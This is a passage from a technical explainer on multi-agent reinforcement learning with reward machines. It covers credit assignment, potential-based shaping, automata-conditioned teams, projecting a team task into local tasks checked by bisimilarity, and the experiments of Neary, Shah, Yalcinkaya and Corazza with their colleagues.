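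Because each table's updates use values from the next table, the agent also learns to prepare for the next stage. Toro Icarte and colleagues tested this with neural networks in place of tables, on a simulated cheetah-like robot that received a reward of 1,000 for every lap between two points. With counterfactual updates, the robot averaged nine laps per episode by the end of training and learned to slow down before each turn. With a hierarchical method, which trained a separate skill for reaching each point as fast as possible, it completed about six laps because it overshot. Without counterfactual updates or the hierarchy, the same base algorithm was no better than random after 30 million steps.

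Counterfactual updates help only when the agent happens to do something useful for another stage. In a second task, the robot earned its reward only at a distant point, after passing four others. Imagining a different machine state does not move the robot closer to that point. The updates helped in some runs but were unreliable. They also take computing time, because the algorithm makes one update per machine state at every step.

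### A billion entries for three agents

A team can use this method unchanged if a single controller observes all the positions and chooses every agent's action. The tables then need an entry for each combination. For the three agents of the buttons task, the total is

100³ positions × 5³ actions × 8 machine states = 1 billion.

Neary and colleagues give a figure of about two billion entries, which would correspond to a machine with 16 states. They considered the memory excessive and ran the centralised learner only on a two-agent task, where an eight-state machine would need 2 million entries. With ten agents, a single machine state would need about 10²⁷ entries.

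The entries also have to be learned, so more memory would not solve the problem. With eight updates per step, three agents would need at least 125 million steps to update every entry once, and one update is rarely enough. Neural networks ease this by estimating similar situations together, but they do not reduce the number of joint actions.

Alternatively, each agent can learn for itself. If its tables cover only its own position and actions, an agent needs 100 × 5 × 8 = 4,000 entries, and three agents need 12,000. But each agent's reward then depends on what the others did.

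### The idle robot

Credit assignment is the problem of working out whose behaviour earned a shared reward. *Learning Symbolic Task Decompositions for Multi-Agent Teams* (Shah, Lauffer and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with three robots that repair communication stations. Any two of the robots must first meet at headquarters, and then the team must visit a red station and a yellow one in either order. If robots 1 and 2 meet, robot 2 visits both stations and robot 3 never moves, the task is complete and all three receive the same reward. Robot 3's learning algorithm then raises its estimate of the value of standing still, which makes the robot more likely to stand still in the next episode.

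The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. If robot 3 does its part well but robot 2 gets lost, robot 3 receives a reward of 0 and its good behaviour appears to have no value.

The shared reward is higher here when Robot 3 helps than when it idles, as the designer intended. Robot 3 starts closest to the red station, so its help could save time, and with discounting, an earlier finish earns a larger reward. If its help cut the task from 20 steps to 15, the discounted reward at γ = 0.9 would rise from 0.12 to 0.21. But this difference is hard to detect while the other two robots are still learning and their results vary from one episode to the next.

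Shah and colleagues' method gives each agent a part of the task and searches for a good way to divide it. They compared it with a baseline in which every agent had the whole task. The baseline earned the lowest reward in all their environments and learned unreliably, which they attribute to how rarely agents receive the reward for the whole task. Rare rewards are a separate problem from idle agents, and the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

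One remedy is to reward each agent for its own part of the task. An agent rewarded only for its own part has no reason to hold a door open for its teammates, so Shah and colleagues add a small reward for completing the whole task. Another remedy is the difference reward, which is the team's score minus the score it would have had without the agent's contribution. For the idle robot this is 1 − 1 = 0. The difference reward measures what each agent contributed, but someone has to calculate or estimate the hypothetical score. Kagan Tumer and co-authors combined difference rewards with a third remedy, potential-based shaping.

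### Extra reward that cancels out

Shaping means adding reward for progress so that the agent gets feedback earlier. The danger is that the agent pursues the extra reward instead of the task, as the rendezvous team did when a bonus for meeting made it meet forever. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this kind to extra rewards that lack a particular form. In that form, the designer gives each state s a progress score Φ(s), called its potential, and a step from s to s′ earns the extra reward

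F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over an episode of T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state), because the potentials in between cancel. If the potential is 0 at the end, the total is −Φ(first state), which does not depend on the agent's actions. The extra rewards therefore shift every policy's return by the same amount and leave the optimal policies unchanged.

In the rendezvous, the designer could set the potential to 0.5 while the machine is in u₁, after the meeting, and to 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, the fastest solution earns these extra rewards:

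| Step | Machine | Extra reward | Discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 5) → (2, 4) | stays in u₀ | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 4) → (3, 3) | u₀ → u₁ | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 | 0.405 |
| (3, 3) → (2, 4) | stays in u₁ | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.05 | −0.0405 |
| (2, 4) → (1, 5) | u₁ → u₂ | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | −0.3645 |

The last column adds up to 0 because the team gains extra reward when it meets and loses it by the time it is home. Repeating the meeting earns nothing, since the machine is already in u₁ and each further step subtracts 0.05.

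Toro Icarte and colleagues also derive potentials from the machine itself. They treat it as a small decision problem in which the agent can cause any event at will, solve that problem, and use the negated value of each machine state as its potential. For the coffee task with γ = 0.9, the potential is −0.9 before the agent has coffee, −1 afterwards, and 0 in every final state.

Anyone who inspected only the shaped rewards might wrongly conclude that the designer wanted broken decorations, because breaking one ends the episode and earns 0.9 or 1.0. The algorithm cannot give this ending a worse potential than a successful one, because the cancellation would no longer work. Once the agent has coffee, delivering it earns 2, breaking a decoration earns 1, and wandering forever earns 0.1 per step, which is also worth 1 after discounting. The ranking is still correct, because these are the original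 values of 1, 0 and 0, each raised by 1. The guarantee covers only which policies are optimal, not how fast the agent finds them. In the experiments, this shaping helped Q-learning on grids but did not help in the continuous environments.

With several learners, the guarantee is instead that shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged, as Devlin and Kudenko (2011) prove in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. A cooperative task can have bad equilibria as well as good ones. For example, if agents 2 and 3 both stay away from the red button, neither has a reason to change, because neither can activate it alone.

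Shaping can affect whether the agents end up in such an equilibrium, although it does not remove it. Devlin and Kudenko prove that for Q-learning, shaping is equivalent to adding the potentials to the initial values in the table. Shaping therefore changes what the agents try first, and in Devlin and Kudenko's experiments this sometimes changed the joint policy they settled on. Depending on the potential, shaping can steer a team towards the best equilibrium or away from it.

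### One automaton for each agent

The methods described so far train a team for one fixed task. *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2026) trains a team that receives new tasks at the start of every episode. Each agent gets its own automaton, which accepts or rejects a trace instead of outputting a reward. The team receives a reward of 1 when all the automata have accepted, and 0 until then.

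The agents move on a grid with numbered tokens, buttons and doors. One agent's task might be "reach token 6 and then token 8", and another's "reach token 5 and then token 6". A door is open only while an agent stands on a button of the same colour, so an agent may have to stop working on its own task to let a teammate through. The agents choose their actions separately, but each one sees the whole grid and all the agents' tasks.

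This format suits tasks that divide into one list per agent. For a condition that links the agents, such as "agent 2 starts only after agent 1 has finished", agent 2's automaton would need events that depend on what agent 1 has done. The definitions allow such events, but in the experiments an agent's events are only the tokens it reaches itself.

An agent that knew only its original task would have to remember which tokens it had already reached. To avoid this, the method updates each automaton after every step so that it describes only the remaining task. It feeds in the latest event, makes the resulting state the new initial state, and reduces the automaton to its smallest equivalent form. Once the first agent has reached token 6, its task becomes "reach token 8". A single-task method can give the agent just the name of the current machine state, such as u₃, but here the automaton changes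 from episode to episode, so the same name can stand for different remaining tasks.

Yalcinkaya and colleagues prove that agents can do just as well seeing the remaining automata as seeing the full history. As the discount factor γ approaches 1, the best discounted return approaches the highest possible probability of completing all tasks. In training they set γ to 0.99, which still favours speed. Certain success after 100 steps has an expected discounted return of 0.37, while a 50% chance of success after 10 steps has one of 0.45. Training would therefore favour the faster but less reliable option, even though the stated goal is to maximise the probability of success.

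For credit assignment, they give each agent i a potential Φᵢ, which is 1 if its own task is complete and 0 otherwise. Let R be the team reward, A the list of everyone's remaining automata before the step, and A′ the list after it. Agent i receives

Rᵢ = R + γΦᵢ(A′) − Φᵢ(A).

With γ = 0.99, an agent receives a reward of 0.99 for completing its own task and then a penalty of 0.01 at every step until the whole team has finished. The agent gets immediate feedback on its own work, and the small penalty discourages it from standing idle afterwards.

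In an endless episode, the losses would exactly cancel the gain for an agent whose teammates never finished. Devlin and Kudenko's proof, on which Yalcinkaya and colleagues rely, covers endless sequences, but training episodes have a time limit. If one stops 100 steps after an agent has completed its task, the agent keeps about 0.36 even though the team failed. Resetting the potential to 0 when time runs out would remove this surplus, but the published formula does not include that step. An agent could therefore favour its own task over helping a teammate when help is unlikely to succeed. The effect shrinks as episodes get longer.

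The agents' neural network also has to interpret automata. Learning this while learning to move is difficult, so Yalcinkaya and colleagues first train a separate network to turn each automaton into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and keep that network fixed while the agents learn. Two automata have the same embedding only if they describe the same task, and similar tasks have similar embeddings, so skills can transfer between tasks. All agents use copies of one policy, which receives the embeddings of all agents' remaining tasks, the identity of the agent using it, and that agent's view of the grid.

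After training, the team can also use its value estimates to assign tasks. Every agent predicts its return under each possible assignment, and the team picks the assignment with the highest total. This choice is optimal if the predictions are exact, but they are learned estimates. The number of assignments grows quickly, from 2 for two agents to 24 for four and about 3.6 million for ten.

### Which parts of the method mattered

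Yalcinkaya and colleagues trained teams in four layouts, two with two agents and two with four, using five random seeds for each. In the "Buttons" layouts, the agents start in nearly equivalent positions, while in the "Rooms" layouts, some agents are better placed for certain tasks. The training tasks had automata with at most five states. Some tasks included tokens to avoid or conditional requirements, such as having to reach token 4 if the agent touched token 3 too early.

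They tested each component by training variants without it. One set of variants replaced the remaining automata with a recurrent network that had to track progress by itself. None of these exceeded a success probability of 0.5 in the two-agent layouts. No variant without shaping escaped poor solutions in any layout, even when it had the remaining automata and the pretrained embeddings. Complete information about the state of the task was therefore not enough for the agents to learn from a reward that came only when everyone had finished.

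The evidence for pretrained embeddings is more mixed. In the two-agent Buttons layout, teams that learned to read automata during training did better than teams with pretrained embeddings. In the two-agent Rooms layout, both versions reached about the same success rate. Pretraining had a clear advantage with four agents, but the comparison was not quite even because the version without pretraining ran out of graphics memory and had to train on 32 parallel copies of the environment instead of 64.

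The trained teams then attempted automata with up to ten states. The table gives their success rates on tasks that consist of reaching tokens in order, with tasks assigned at random, over 1,000 episodes per seed:

| Layout | How the team reads automata | Up to 5 states | Up to 10 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms, two agents | Pretrained embeddings | 0.890 | 0.723 |
| Rooms, two agents | Learned during training | 0.915 | 0.851 |
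| Buttons, four agents | Pretrained embeddings | 0.751 | 0.482 |
| Buttons, four agents | Learned during training | 0.725 | 0.345 |

Tasks with tokens to avoid were harder. On the larger automata of this kind, the four-agent Buttons team with pretrained embeddings succeeded only 28% of the time. The policies had not been trained on these larger automata, although the embedding network's own training had included automata with up to ten states.

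Four-agent teams succeed less often than two-agent teams partly because every agent must succeed. If agents succeeded independently, a team rate of 0.890 for two agents would mean about 0.94 per agent, and 0.751 for four agents would mean about 0.93. For the larger automata, the per-agent rates would be 0.85 and 0.83. This comparison is rough because the agents depend on each other for doors and the layouts differ. Still, it suggests that individual agents were nearly as reliable in the larger team, and that longer tasks hurt more than additional teammates did.

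Choosing the assignment by learned values made almost no difference in the Buttons layouts, where it hardly matters which agent gets which task. It helped in the Rooms layouts, where the four-agent team with pretrained embeddings improved from 0.764 to 0.830 on tasks with tokens to avoid.

Individual episodes also show cooperation that nobody had programmed. In one, two agents headed for the same room took turns holding the door so that they could enter together. In another, an agent without a task of its own opened a door for a teammate whose automaton allowed either one token in the other room or two tokens in its current room. The teammate took the shorter option. These are selected examples, so they show that the teams can behave this way but not how often they do.

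Yalcinkaya and colleagues found no earlier method for the same problem, so their results show which parts of their method matter but not how it compares with alternatives. They tested it only on grids with identical agents. The method assumes that the labelling functions are known and fixed, so that "token 6" means the same thing in training and in use. It also assumes that every agent observes the full state of the environment, which is impossible in many teams. In the work of Neary and colleagues, each agent sees only its own position and a few events, so it needs a task it can follow from those events alone.

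## When can a team's task be split into a separate reward for each agent?

Neary and colleagues derive a local task for each agent by projecting the team reward machine onto the agent's local event set. The decomposition is valid if the team task is complete exactly when every local task is complete. The designer can check most of the requirements for this before training starts.

### Choosing the events

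For the buttons task, Neary and colleagues use these local event sets:

- Agent 1: yellow, red, goal
- Agent 2: yellow, green, 2 on, 2 off, red
- Agent 3: green, 3 on, 3 off, red

Every event has to appear in at least one set, and an event in several sets is called shared. Yellow, green and red are shared here, and they mark the points where one agent depends on another. For example, Agent 2 cannot press the yellow button, but it needs to know when the button has been pressed because that opens its path.

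A designer could avoid the choice by giving all eight events to every agent. Each local machine would then be a copy of the team machine, so the team task would be complete whenever all the copies were. Any task can be split this way, but each agent would still earn a reward only for the whole task, and the agents would have to tell each other about every event. The practical question is how few events each agent needs.

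### Merging the states an agent cannot distinguish

Projection merges states of the team machine by two rules:

1. If an event outside the agent's set leads from one state to another, merge the two states.
2. If two merged states both have a transition for the same event in the agent's set, merge the states that these transitions lead to.

The first rule exists because an agent that cannot see an event cannot tell whether the machine has changed state. The second rule ensures that the local machine never has two possible next states for one event. The procedure repeats the second rule until nothing is left to merge.

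Each group of merged states becomes one state of the local machine. The group that contains u₀ is the initial state. An event leads from one group to another if it leads from some state in the first to some state in the second. A group is final if it contains a final state of the team machine, and the local machine outputs a reward of 1 when it enters a final group.

Agent 1 cannot see the green button, which leads from u₁ to u₂. It also cannot see its teammates stepping on and off the red button, and these events connect u₂, u₃, u₄ and u₅. The five states from u₁ to u₅ therefore become one, and the diamond in the team machine disappears. The same procedure gives these results for the three agents:

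| Agent | States that merge | Local task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | u₁ to u₅ | yellow, then red, then goal |
| 2 | u₂ with u₄; u₃ with u₅; u₆ with u₇ | yellow, green, 2 on, red; "2 off" undoes "2 on" |
| 3 | u₀ with u₁; u₂ with u₃; u₄ with u₅; u₆ with u₇ | green, 3 on, red; "3 off" undoes "3 on" |

Agents 2 and 3 cannot see agent 1 reach the goal, so u₆ and u₇ are the same state for them. This merged state is final because it contains u₇. Both agents therefore complete their tasks and receive their rewards as soon as the team activates the red button, even if agent 1 then gets lost, which is the kind of credit assignment the split is meant to provide.

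### Checking that the parts add up to the task

To find out what the local tasks require together, the designer can run the local machines side by side. This is called parallel composition, written M₁ ∥ M₂ for two machines M₁ and M₂. A state of the composition is a pair (u, v) with one state from each machine. If δ₁ and δ₂ are the two transition functions, an event e changes the pair as follows:

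- If e is in both event sets and both machines have a transition for it, the next state is (δ₁(u, e), δ₂(v, e)).
- If e is only in the first set and the first machine has a transition for it, the next state is (δ₁(u, e), v).
- If e is only in the second set and the second machine has a transition for it, the next state is (u, δ₂(v, e)).
- Otherwise, the composition has no transition for e.

So a shared event triggers a transition in both machines or in neither. The composition is in a final state when both machines are in final states. More machines can be added one at a time.

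In the buttons task, the local machines of agents 1, 2 and 3 have 4, 5 and 4 states. Events can reach only eight of the 80 combinations, and these correspond to the eight states of the team machine. The yellow event moves the machines of agents 1 and 2 together, and green moves those of agents 2 and 3. "2 on" and "3 on" then move one machine each, in either order. Red moves all three machines, and goal moves only agent 1's.

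The formal test for such a match is bisimilarity. Two machines M and M′ with the same events are bisimilar, written M ≅ M′, if there is a relation ~ between their states with three properties:

- The initial states are related: u₀ ~ u₀′.
- If u ~ u′, then u and u′ are either both final or both not final.
- If u ~ u′ and one of them has a transition for an event e, then so does the other, and the next states are related: δ(u, e) ~ δ′(u′, e).

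Let M be the team machine, M₁ to M_N the local machines of N agents, and ξ a trace. Write Pᵢ(ξ) for the trace that remains after deleting every event outside agent i's set, and write M(ξ) = 1 if ξ completes the task of M. Neary and colleagues prove that if M ≅ M₁ ∥ … ∥ M_N, then for every trace ξ,

M(ξ) = 1 if and only if Mᵢ(Pᵢ(ξ)) = 1 for every agent i.

The result holds because bisimilar machines complete on the same traces. The team machine therefore completes exactly when the composition does, which by definition is when all the local machines complete. Shah and colleagues define a valid decomposition by this bisimilarity condition.

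The trace yellow, green, 2 on, 3 on, red, goal completes the team task. Agent 1's part of the trace is yellow, red, goal. Agent 2's is yellow, green, 2 on, red, and agent 3's is green, 3 on, red. Each part completes that agent's local task. If "2 on" is missing, the parts for agents 1 and 3 don't change and still complete their local tasks. Agent 2's machine, however, has no transition for red after yellow and green, so agent 2's local task is incomplete. The team task is also incomplete.

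### Which event sets pass the check

Half of the theorem holds for any choice of event sets. Each local machine is always in the group that contains the team machine's current state, so when the team machine reaches a final state, every local machine has reached one too. A bad split can fail only when all the agents complete their parts and earn full reward although the team has not done the task.

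Karimadini and Lin (2011), in *Cooperative Tasking for Deterministic Specification Automata*, study the same problem for automata without rewards. They prove that a composition permits everything the original automaton permits, and they give exact conditions under which it permits nothing more. Two of their four conditions are easy to check by hand:

- If the automaton allows a choice between two events, some agent must have both in its set, unless both can happen in either order.
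- If two events follow one another, some agent must have both in its set, unless swapping them makes no difference to what can happen afterwards.

The other two conditions deal with local automata that no longer record which branch of the task the team is following. One requires that combining pieces of different branches does not create a new, illegal sequence. The other deals with local automata in which one event can lead to several next states, a case that Neary and colleagues avoid with their second merging rule.

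In the buttons task, yellow must come before green, and agent 2 reads both. Red must come before goal, and agent 1 reads both. No agent reads both "2 on" and "3 on", but their order does not matter.

If the designer removed green from agent 3's set, no agent would read both green and "3 on". The trace (3 on, yellow, green, 2 on, red, goal) would then complete all three local tasks, but the team machine would reject it because agent 3 stepped onto the red button before anyone pressed the green one. Putting green back repairs the split. Karimadini and Lin recommend this type of repair in general, and Neary and colleagues also suggest adding events and checking again.

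A program can build the composition and compare it with the team machine, which avoids checking conditions by hand. The comparison takes time proportional to the number of events times the total number of states in the two machines. This is fast for the buttons task, but the number of states in the composition can grow exponentially with the number of agents. Karimadini and Lin's conditions can reduce the work, though in the worst case the time needed to check them also grows exponentially.

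Choosing event sets can also be automated. Shah and colleagues use an existing method that generates valid decompositions and ranks them higher when each agent has few events and the numbers are similar across agents. They note that a valid decomposition may still be slow or impossible to carry out in a particular environment, because the validity check uses only the automata.

### Leaving out the yellow button

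Neary and colleagues show the effect of a bad choice of events by removing yellow from agent 1's set. Agent 1 can then no longer tell u₀ from u₁, so the states from u₀ to u₅ all merge. Its local task becomes "wait for red, then go to the goal". Agent 1 is supposed to press the yellow button but now has no reason to, so the team gets stuck at the first step.

The bisimilarity check does not catch this mistake. Agent 2's machine still requires yellow before green, so the composition has the same eight states and the same transitions as before. The split still orders the events correctly, but the only agent that still reads "yellow" has no way of knowing when it happens in the environment.

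A second condition rules this out. Each agent needs a local labelling function Lᵢ, which outputs events based only on the agent's own position and the state of its local machine. The team's labelling function L is decomposable if there are local functions such that

- each Lᵢ outputs at most one event at a time, and
- L outputs an event exactly when Lᵢ outputs it for every agent i that has the event in its set.

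Neary and colleagues construct Lᵢ to output an event whenever, as far as agent i can tell, the event could be happening. Agent 2's function outputs "red" only when agent 2 is on the red button, and agent 3's does so only when agent 3 is on it. Agent 1's position is irrelevant to this event, so its function outputs "red" at every step once the yellow button has been pressed. All three functions output "red" together only when agents 2 and 3 are both on the red button and the machine is in u₅, which is when L outputs "red".

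With the original sets, agent 2's function outputs "yellow" at every step, since agent 1 might be on the yellow button at any time. Agent 1's function outputs it only when agent 1 is on the button, which corrects agent 2's guess. If yellow is only in agent 2's set, nothing corrects the guess, and agent 2's machine moves on immediately as if its path were open. Testing only for bisimilarity would miss this error, so Neary and colleagues also require that for every event, at least one agent with the event in its set can rule it out from its own situation.

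### Synchronisation and independent movement

Even with suitable labelling functions, the agents have to communicate while they work. When an agent's function outputs a shared event, the agent asks the teammates who share it whether their functions output it too. If all of them do, all these agents' machines move, and otherwise none do. In the buttons task, the agents have to confirm the yellow, green and red events, but not the other five.

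The trace yellow, red, goal, green, 2 on, 3 on, red shows why they need to. If each machine ignores events for which it has no transition, agent 1's machine accepts the early "red" and then "goal", which completes its task. The other two machines ignore the early "red" and complete their tasks at the second one. All three agents have earned their rewards, but the team machine is in u₆, which still requires agent 1 to reach the goal. The theorem excludes this case because a trace counts as complete only if the machine has a transition for every event in it. In a running team, synchronisation also prevents it, since agents 2 and 3 would not have confirmed the early "red".

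Neary and colleagues also assume independent dynamics, meaning that each agent's next local state depends only on its own current state and action:

p(s′ | s, a) = p₁(s₁′ | s₁, a₁) × … × p_N(s_N′ | s_N, a_N).

This assumption excludes environments where agents can block or push each other. Read strictly, it also excludes the buttons task, since agent 2 can cross the yellow region only after agent 1 has pressed a button. Corazza, Partovi Aria and colleagues (2025), in *Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information*, use a slightly weaker assumption that allows this task. Under their assumption, an agent's movement can also depend on the state of its local machine. Agent 1's machine reads red, agent 2's reads yellow and agent 3's reads green, so each machine records whether the region in its agent's path is open.

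The theorem extends from traces to the agents' movements in the environment if the machines are bisimilar, the labelling function is decomposable and the agents synchronise. The team's movements then complete the team task exactly when every agent's movements complete its local task.

### How often the team succeeds

This result also gives limits on how often the team succeeds. Let Vᵢ be the probability that agent i completes its local task when the whole team is acting, and let V be the probability that the team completes its task. Then

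max(0, V₁ + … + V_N − (N − 1)) ≤ V ≤ min(V₁, …, V_N).

The upper bound holds because the team fails whenever any one agent fails. The lower bound is the worst case, in which no two agents fail in the same episode. If three agents each succeed with probability 0.95, each fails in 5% of episodes, so the team fails in at most 15% and succeeds with probability at least 0.85. The same calculation gives a lower bound of 0.5 for ten agents and 0 for twenty. Each agent in a team of ten would need a success probability of 0.995 to guarantee the team 0.95.

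The guarantee underestimates the team's success rate if agents fail independently. Ten such agents, each with a 0.95 chance of success, would all succeed with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. In the buttons task, the team's success rate reaches the upper bound. Agent 1 cannot complete its part until the team activates the red button, and by then agents 2 and 3 have completed theirs, so the team's success rate equals agent 1's.

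The bounds use undiscounted rewards, so they concern whether the team finishes, not how long it takes. The local success rates must also be measured in episodes with the real team, because an agent that practises with simulated teammates may nearly always succeed even if its real teammates rarely press the red button.

### Training each agent alone

Neary and colleagues use the split to train the agents separately, with an algorithm called decentralised Q-learning with projected reward machines (DQPRM). Each agent practises in its own copy of the environment, without teammates:

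1. The agent chooses an action using the value table for the current state of its local machine, and moves.
2. Its local labelling function outputs an event or nothing.
3. If no other agent shares the event, the local machine moves to its next state. If the event is shared, the machine moves only with a fixed probability, which stands in for confirmation by the teammates. In the experiments this probability is 0.3.
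4. The agent updates its tables with Q-learning for reward machines, using the reward from its local machine.

When agent 1 practises, it must first find the yellow button and stay there until the simulated confirmation arrives, which takes 3.3 steps on average. Its labelling function then outputs "red" at every step, so wherever agent 1 is, the red region opens after another 3.3 steps on average. In their lecture slides, Alechina and Logan describe this as injecting events that an agent can observe but cannot cause.

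Neary and colleagues call the approach optimistic because simulated teammates always do their part eventually. Real teammates take longer than 3.3 steps to reach the red button. This does little harm in the buttons task, where agent 1 should go to the edge of the red region however long it has to wait. It could matter in a task where slow teammates leave an agent time for another subtask, since an agent trained with quick simulated teammates would not learn to use that time.

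Training each agent alone keeps its practice environment from changing while its teammates learn, which removes one of the main difficulties of learning in a team. It also keeps the tables small. With 100 positions and five actions, the three agents need 2,000, 2,500 and 2,000 entries, or 6,500 in total, while a central controller needs a billion.

After training, the agents act together in one environment. Each follows its learned policy and tracks its own local machine, and they communicate only to confirm shared events. The team reward machine then determines whether they have completed the task. Corazza and colleagues' version of the algorithm includes the bisimilarity check and does not train the agents if the check fails.

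### The experiments of 2021

Neary and colleagues compared four methods:

- **DQPRM**, as described above.
- **Centralised Q-learning**, in which one controller with the team reward machine chooses all the actions.
- **Independent Q-learning**, in which each agent has its own table and learns alongside the others.
- **Hierarchical independent learning**, in which each agent learns a set of skills, such as going to the yellow button, and a higher-level policy that chooses between them.

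The experiments used the buttons task and two versions of the rendezvous task, one with two agents and one with ten. In the rendezvous task, all agents meet before going to their separate goals. All tasks took place on a 10 × 10 grid with episodes of 1,000 steps. The researchers periodically tested the agents and recorded how many steps the team needed to complete the task. They ran each experiment ten times and reported medians. For DQPRM, one training step means one step by every agent, so the method gets no advantage from training the agents separately.

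In the two-agent rendezvous, DQPRM learned to complete the task more than ten times faster than the centralised method. The hierarchical method did slightly better than DQPRM, so for a small team with a single meeting, splitting the reward machine had no clear advantage over learning a set of skills.

With ten agents, DQPRM quickly learned to complete the rendezvous, while independent and hierarchical learners did not within the allowed training time. Ten agents are very unlikely to meet by chance. As a rough estimate, if each independently spent a tenth of its time on the meeting square, all ten would be there together in one of every ten billion steps. A DQPRM agent that spent as much time there while practicing alone would receive the simulated signal in about 3% of its steps.

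DQPRM also did best in the buttons task, where its team finished 20 steps sooner than the hierarchical learners. Neary and colleagues think the hierarchical method probably could not represent the best policies. Until the team had activated the red button, agent 1 could not choose the skill "go to the goal". Its other skills were going to the yellow button and staying out of the coloured regions, and it would not learn from either to walk up to the red region before then.

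Neary and colleagues left the centralised method out of their experiment on the buttons task. Corazza and colleagues later ran a centralised learner on a modified version with one-way doors, using a computer with 515 GB of memory. The learner did not converge within a million steps in either of two runs.

The ten-agent result is good evidence that the split helps when many agents must coordinate at a few points. But unlike independent learners, DQPRM agents earned rewards for their own parts and practised without real teammates, and the experiments do not show how much each difference contributed. Neary and colleagues did not test QMIX, a well-known method from 2018 that trains agents together but lets them act separately. They argue that the joint training in this type of method can need a lot of experience, but their evidence comes from their own centralised learner.

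## What happens when the split is wrong or the agents get in each other's way?

In the generator task of Corazza and colleagues, two agents on a grid must start a generator during a flood. Agent 1 closes a pipe to stop the flooding (event P) and unlocks a door (event D), in either order. Agent 2 waits for the door to open, goes through and starts the generator (event G). If agent 2 starts the generator before agent 1 closes the pipe, the team enters an unsafe state and can no longer earn a reward.

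| State | What has happened | Events that change the state |
|---|---|---|
| u₀ | Nothing yet | P → u₁; D → u₂ |
| u₁ | Pipe closed, door still locked | D → u₃ |
| u₂ | Door open, pipe not closed | P → u₃; G → u₄ |
| u₃ | Pipe closed and door open | G → u₅, with reward 1 |
| u₄ | Generator started during the flood | none |
| u₅ | Task complete | none |

Agent 1 reads P and D, and agent 2 reads D and G. Agent 1 does not tell agent 2 whether the pipe is closed, so agent 2 cannot distinguish u₂ from u₃, and projection merges them. Both states have a transition for G, so the second merging rule merges u₄ with u₅. The unsafe outcome and the successful one become a single state of agent 2's machine, which is final because it contains u₅. Agent 2's local task is therefore "D, then G", and agent 1's is "P and D in either order".

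The trace D, G, P shows the consequence:

| Event | Team machine | Agent 1's machine | Agent 2's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | u₀ → u₂ | Waits for P | Waits for G |
| G | u₂ → u₄, unsafe | No change | Complete, reward 1 |
| P | Stays in u₄, reward 0 | Complete, reward 1 | No change |

Both agents complete their local tasks, but the team has failed. Agent 2 gets its reward after D and G, whether or not agent 1 ever reaches the pipe. The split fails the strict validity test because the two local machines together accept a trace that the team machine rejects. The algorithm of Neary and colleagues therefore has no guarantee for this split.

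The designer could repair the split by adding P to agent 2's event set. Agent 2's machine would then be a copy of the team machine and would keep the unsafe state separate. But agent 1 would have to tell agent 2 when it closes the pipe, and the task does not allow that message.

### A rule about which orders are possible

Corazza and colleagues keep the event sets and use a fact about the map instead. A one-way ramp separates the pipe from the door, so agent 1 cannot return to the pipe once it has unlocked the door. The trace D, G, P can never occur in this environment, although the automata don't rule it out.

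An expert writes this fact in temporal logic as a causal rule that P never happens after D. Software translates the rule into an automaton C with three states. C starts in q₀, moves to q₁ when D occurs, and moves to q₂ if P occurs after that. It can never leave q₂, and a trace that ends there breaks the rule.

The relaxed test compares the team machine M with the local machines M₁ to M_N after composing both sides with C:

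M ∥ C ≅ (M₁ ∥ … ∥ M_N) ∥ C.

In this version of parallel composition, an event that only one component can process moves only that component. A combined state is final only if C also accepts the trace. After D, G, P, both local machines are final and the team machine is not, but C is in q₂ on both sides, so neither side counts as complete. After P, D, G, both sides are complete. The two sides now match on every trace, so the split passes the relaxed test.

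Corazza and colleagues prove that, for every trace that can occur in the environment, the team task is then complete exactly when all local tasks are. The bounds on the team's success rate also carry over. The researchers also prove that any split passing the strict test passes the relaxed one, so adding a rule never disqualifies a good split.

The relaxed test does not change agent 2's reward. Suppose agent 1 has learned to close the pipe first but opens the door too early in 5% of episodes. In those episodes, agent 2 starts the generator during the flood and receives its full reward. The theorem still holds, because agent 1 has failed its own task and the team has failed too. But the team machine outputs 0 both for an unsafe start and for running out of time, so one cannot tell from a 95% success rate whether the other 5% of episodes were unsafe starts or timeouts.

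### When the rule is false

The relaxed test checks whether the rule is strong enough to rule out disagreements between the machines, but not whether the rule is true. A false rule that G never happens would let any split of the generator task pass, because neither side could ever be complete. The proofs by Corazza and colleagues assume that the rule holds for every trace the environment can produce, which the expert has to ensure.

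Suppose agent 1 can in fact climb the ramp, and the door is on its way to the pipe. Trained alone, agent 1 opens the door first because that route is shorter. If agent 2 then reaches the generator before agent 1 reaches the pipe, both agents complete their local tasks in every episode. The formula gives a lower bound of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for the team's success rate, but the true rate is 0.

A rule that fails only occasionally does less damage. The team can fail while all its agents succeed only in an episode that breaks the rule. If this happens with probability ε, the lower bound becomes

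V ≥ V₁ + … + V_N − (N − 1) − ε.

With ε = 0.01, the team's guarantee drops by at most one percentage point. The upper bound does not depend on the rule, because the local tasks are complete whenever the team task is. To use the corrected lower bound, the designer must estimate ε in the environment where the team will work. Training in a simulator with the ramp built in would give an estimate of 0 even if the real ramp had worn flat.

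### Ending hopeless episodes early

The same rule can shorten training. If agent 1 opens the door first while practising, its local machine still waits for P, and the agent wanders for the rest of the episode with no chance of a reward. Corazza and colleagues combine the local machine with C and calculate the highest future reward available from each combined state. The program ends the episode when it reaches a state where this value is 0.

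In the generator task, this also gives some protection against a false rule. Agent 1 never receives a reward for opening the door first, even if the ramp works both ways, so it learns to start with the pipe. The protection is accidental and depends on using the same rule for the validity test and to shorten training. In a second task, Corazza and colleagues used a different rule for each.

The second task takes place in a laboratory after either a fire or a radioactive spill, which are equally likely. One agent can detect heat and the other radiation, and they have to go to the right tool for the accident. The researchers ran the generator and laboratory experiments 50 times each and compared their method with a central controller trained by Q-learning. On the generator task, separate training converged in about a tenth as many steps as central training. The causal rule also helped the central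 controller. On the laboratory task, separate training again needed much less experience.

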